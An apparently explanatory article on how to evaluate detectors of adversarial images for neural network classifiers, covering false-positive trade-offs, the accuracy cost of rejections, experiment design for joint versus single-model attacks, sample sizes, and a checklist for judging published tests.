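A detector whose flags are mostly wrong can still be useful. In the example, only about one in 16,000 of the accepted inputs is adversarial, compared with one in 1,000 of all inputs. If a flag only triggers a slower second check, an operator may tolerate a false-positive rate of 8 percent. But if a flag makes a vehicle brake and its camera takes ten pictures a second, that rate would cause almost one false alarm per second on average.

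Which detector looks better can also depend on how rare attacks are. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 review, reports results averaged over four attacks. The detector SFAD caught 95.1 percent of adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 11.0 percent, while NSS caught 68.0 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.54 percent. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, about 11 percent of NSS's flags are correct, compared with less than 1 percent of SFAD's. A fair ranking would compare their true-positive rates at the same false-positive rate.

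### The cost in clean accuracy

When a system rejects a clean image, it discards a label that was probably correct. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measures this effect for a detector tested against FGSM. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of the whole system, including its rejections.

| False-positive rate | Attacks detected | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
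|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.7% | 91.8% | 71.4% |
| 5% | 86.8% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 95.4% | 84.6% | 97.3% |
| 15% | 97.8% | 80.3% | 98.6% |

Raising the false-positive rate from 1 to 5 percent lowers accuracy on clean images by 3.2 points and raises it on attacked images by 20.1 points. If both kinds of error matter equally, the change is worthwhile only if more than about 14 percent of inputs are adversarial. If an error on an attacked image matters 100 times as much, the change is worthwhile when more than about 0.16 percent are. These break-even points apply to a weak single-step attack, and a stronger one could change them considerably.

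### Isolating the effect of joint optimisation

To find out whether joint examples are harder to detect, a tester has to vary the number of networks in the attack while keeping everything else the same. If the tester also varies whether the attack includes transformations, there are four kinds of example: single-model standard, single-model transformation-robust, joint standard, and joint transformation-robust.

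The tester starts with images that all three networks classify correctly and assigns each image a random target label. For each image, they make one joint example and one single-model example per network, first without transformations in the objective and then with them. All eight versions use the same target label, loss function, pixel limit, optimiser and number of steps. The attack should average its loss terms instead of adding them, so that a fixed size penalty has the same relative weight in every version.

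The eight versions together need 30 loss terms per step, while a joint transformation-robust example alone needs 12. If running time is proportional to the number of terms, 1,000 source images would take about a week on the workstation that Nesti and colleagues used.

Giving every attack the same number of steps is fair only if that number is enough for all of them. The tester can check this by running some of the attacks for twice as many steps. Wang, Ge and colleagues allowed targeted attacks 300 steps in their benchmark, but untargeted attacks only 10.

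For each network's detector, the tester compares the joint example with the single-model example made for that network. The comparison should include only images on which both attacks fooled the network. The tester must also report how many images remain, because the joint attack may succeed only on the easier ones.

The tester scores the voting system separately by counting the images for which the majority label is wrong and fewer than two detectors raise a flag. An example that fools one model but is outvoted by the others does not count as a missed attack.

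Two more sets of single-model examples serve as controls. One matches the L2 size of the joint example made from each image, and the other matches the lead of the target's logit on the network under test. Joint optimisation may make examples harder to detect precisely because it changes their size or the classifier's confidence, so the controls don't replace the main comparison, but they help explain any difference in that comparison.

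| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Each detector catches fewer joint examples, even with size and confidence matched | Something else about joint optimisation makes examples harder to detect |
| The difference disappears when the sizes match | The size of the perturbation explains it |
| The difference disappears when the logit leads match | The classifier's confidence explains it |
| Joint and single-model examples are equally detectable, but transformation-robust ones are much harder to detect than standard ones | Transformations matter, and the number of networks does not |
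| Each detector catches more joint examples | The joint attack struggles to meet all its constraints within the limit |
| The separate detectors do equally well on both, but the voting system accepts more wrong labels from joint examples | Joint examples defeat the vote on the label without being harder to detect |

### How many images a comparison needs

Suppose that a detector catches 900 of 1,000 single-model examples and 850 of the 1,000 joint examples made from the same images. The precision of this 5-point difference depends on how often the detector catches one example of a pair but not the other. If it catches only the single-model example in b pairs and only the joint example in c pairs, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for n pairs is

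(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 70 and c = 20, the interval runs from 3.2 to 6.8 points. If the two kinds of example came from different images, it would run from 2.1 to 7.9 points. With only 100 pairs in the same proportions, it would run from −0.8 to 10.8 points, so the test could not rule out zero difference. Perdomo and Singer, and Sharma and Chen, used 100 images per test, which is enough to establish a very large effect but not a difference of 5 points.

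Testing three networks on the same 1,000 images does not give 3,000 independent trials, because an image that is easy to attack on one network is often easy to attack on the others.

Measuring the false-positive rate also requires a large sample of clean images. If a detector flags none of 100 clean images, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Estimating a rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 images.

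Detection rates vary between training runs, and testing on more images does not remove that variation. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their system three times, and the share of L-infinity attacks it caught on CIFAR-10 at 5 percent false positives had a standard deviation of 5.6 points. With 1,000 adversarial images per run, sampling error would account for only about 1.5 points. Someone testing a defence perturbation could likewise compute several masks and report how much the results vary.

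### A checklist for a published test

1. Did the attack fool every network? Be wary if the paper gives only an average success rate, or none, because failed attacks can then pass for missed detections. Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked the label and perturbation size of every example they kept, and report attack success rates of at least 96.4 percent.

2. What did the attacker know about the detector? Carlini and Wagner distinguish attackers who are unaware of the detector, those who know its type and training method, and those who know all its parameters. A high detection rate against unaware attackers alone is weak evidence. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simpler detectors directly on CIFAR-10, their AUCs were about 0.03 or lower.

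3. Could a better attack have succeeded? An attack with no size limit that still fails on some images suggests gradient masking. The loss function may also be unsuitable. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on a detector that randomly switches off parts of the network left 60 percent of the examples detectable. They then added up the losses for several fixed random versions of the network, in effect a joint attack, and evaded the detector 98 percent of the time.

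4. Did the test include unfamiliar attacks? A detector may work only against the kind of attack its designers used. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99 percent of examples from simple attacks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent, with 28 percent false positives.

5. How did the researchers count failed attacks? Xu and colleagues report detection rates for successful and failed examples separately, because flagging a failed attack can give early warning but does not prevent an error. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) uses the share of targeted attacks that both fool the classifier and pass the detector at a stated false-positive rate. *MEAD* (2022) applies a stricter test, in which an image counts as detected only if the detector catches every successful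 attack on it. A detector that independently catches 90 percent of each of three successful attacks would score only 73 percent.

6. How similar are the networks? If examples made for one network usually fool the others, single-model and joint examples hardly differ, and comparing them will reveal little. The paper should report transfer between every pair of networks. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, a basic iterative attack on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 36.5 percent of images but the transformer ViT on only 7.5 percent. Results for three convolutional networks may therefore not apply to a more varied system.

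7. How much do the results depend on chance? A single training run or random seed is a warning sign. Tehabsim and colleagues reran one published detector with at least 50 seeds on each of four language models. By average AUC, the seed in the released configuration ranked first on three models and second on the other.

8. Can other researchers repeat the test? Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied because the code was not available, even after they contacted the authors. Without code, it is hard to tell whether a new attack failed because the detector is strong or because the rebuilt version differs from the original. Publishing the adversarial images and the score of every image as well would let readers recalculate the detection rate at any threshold.
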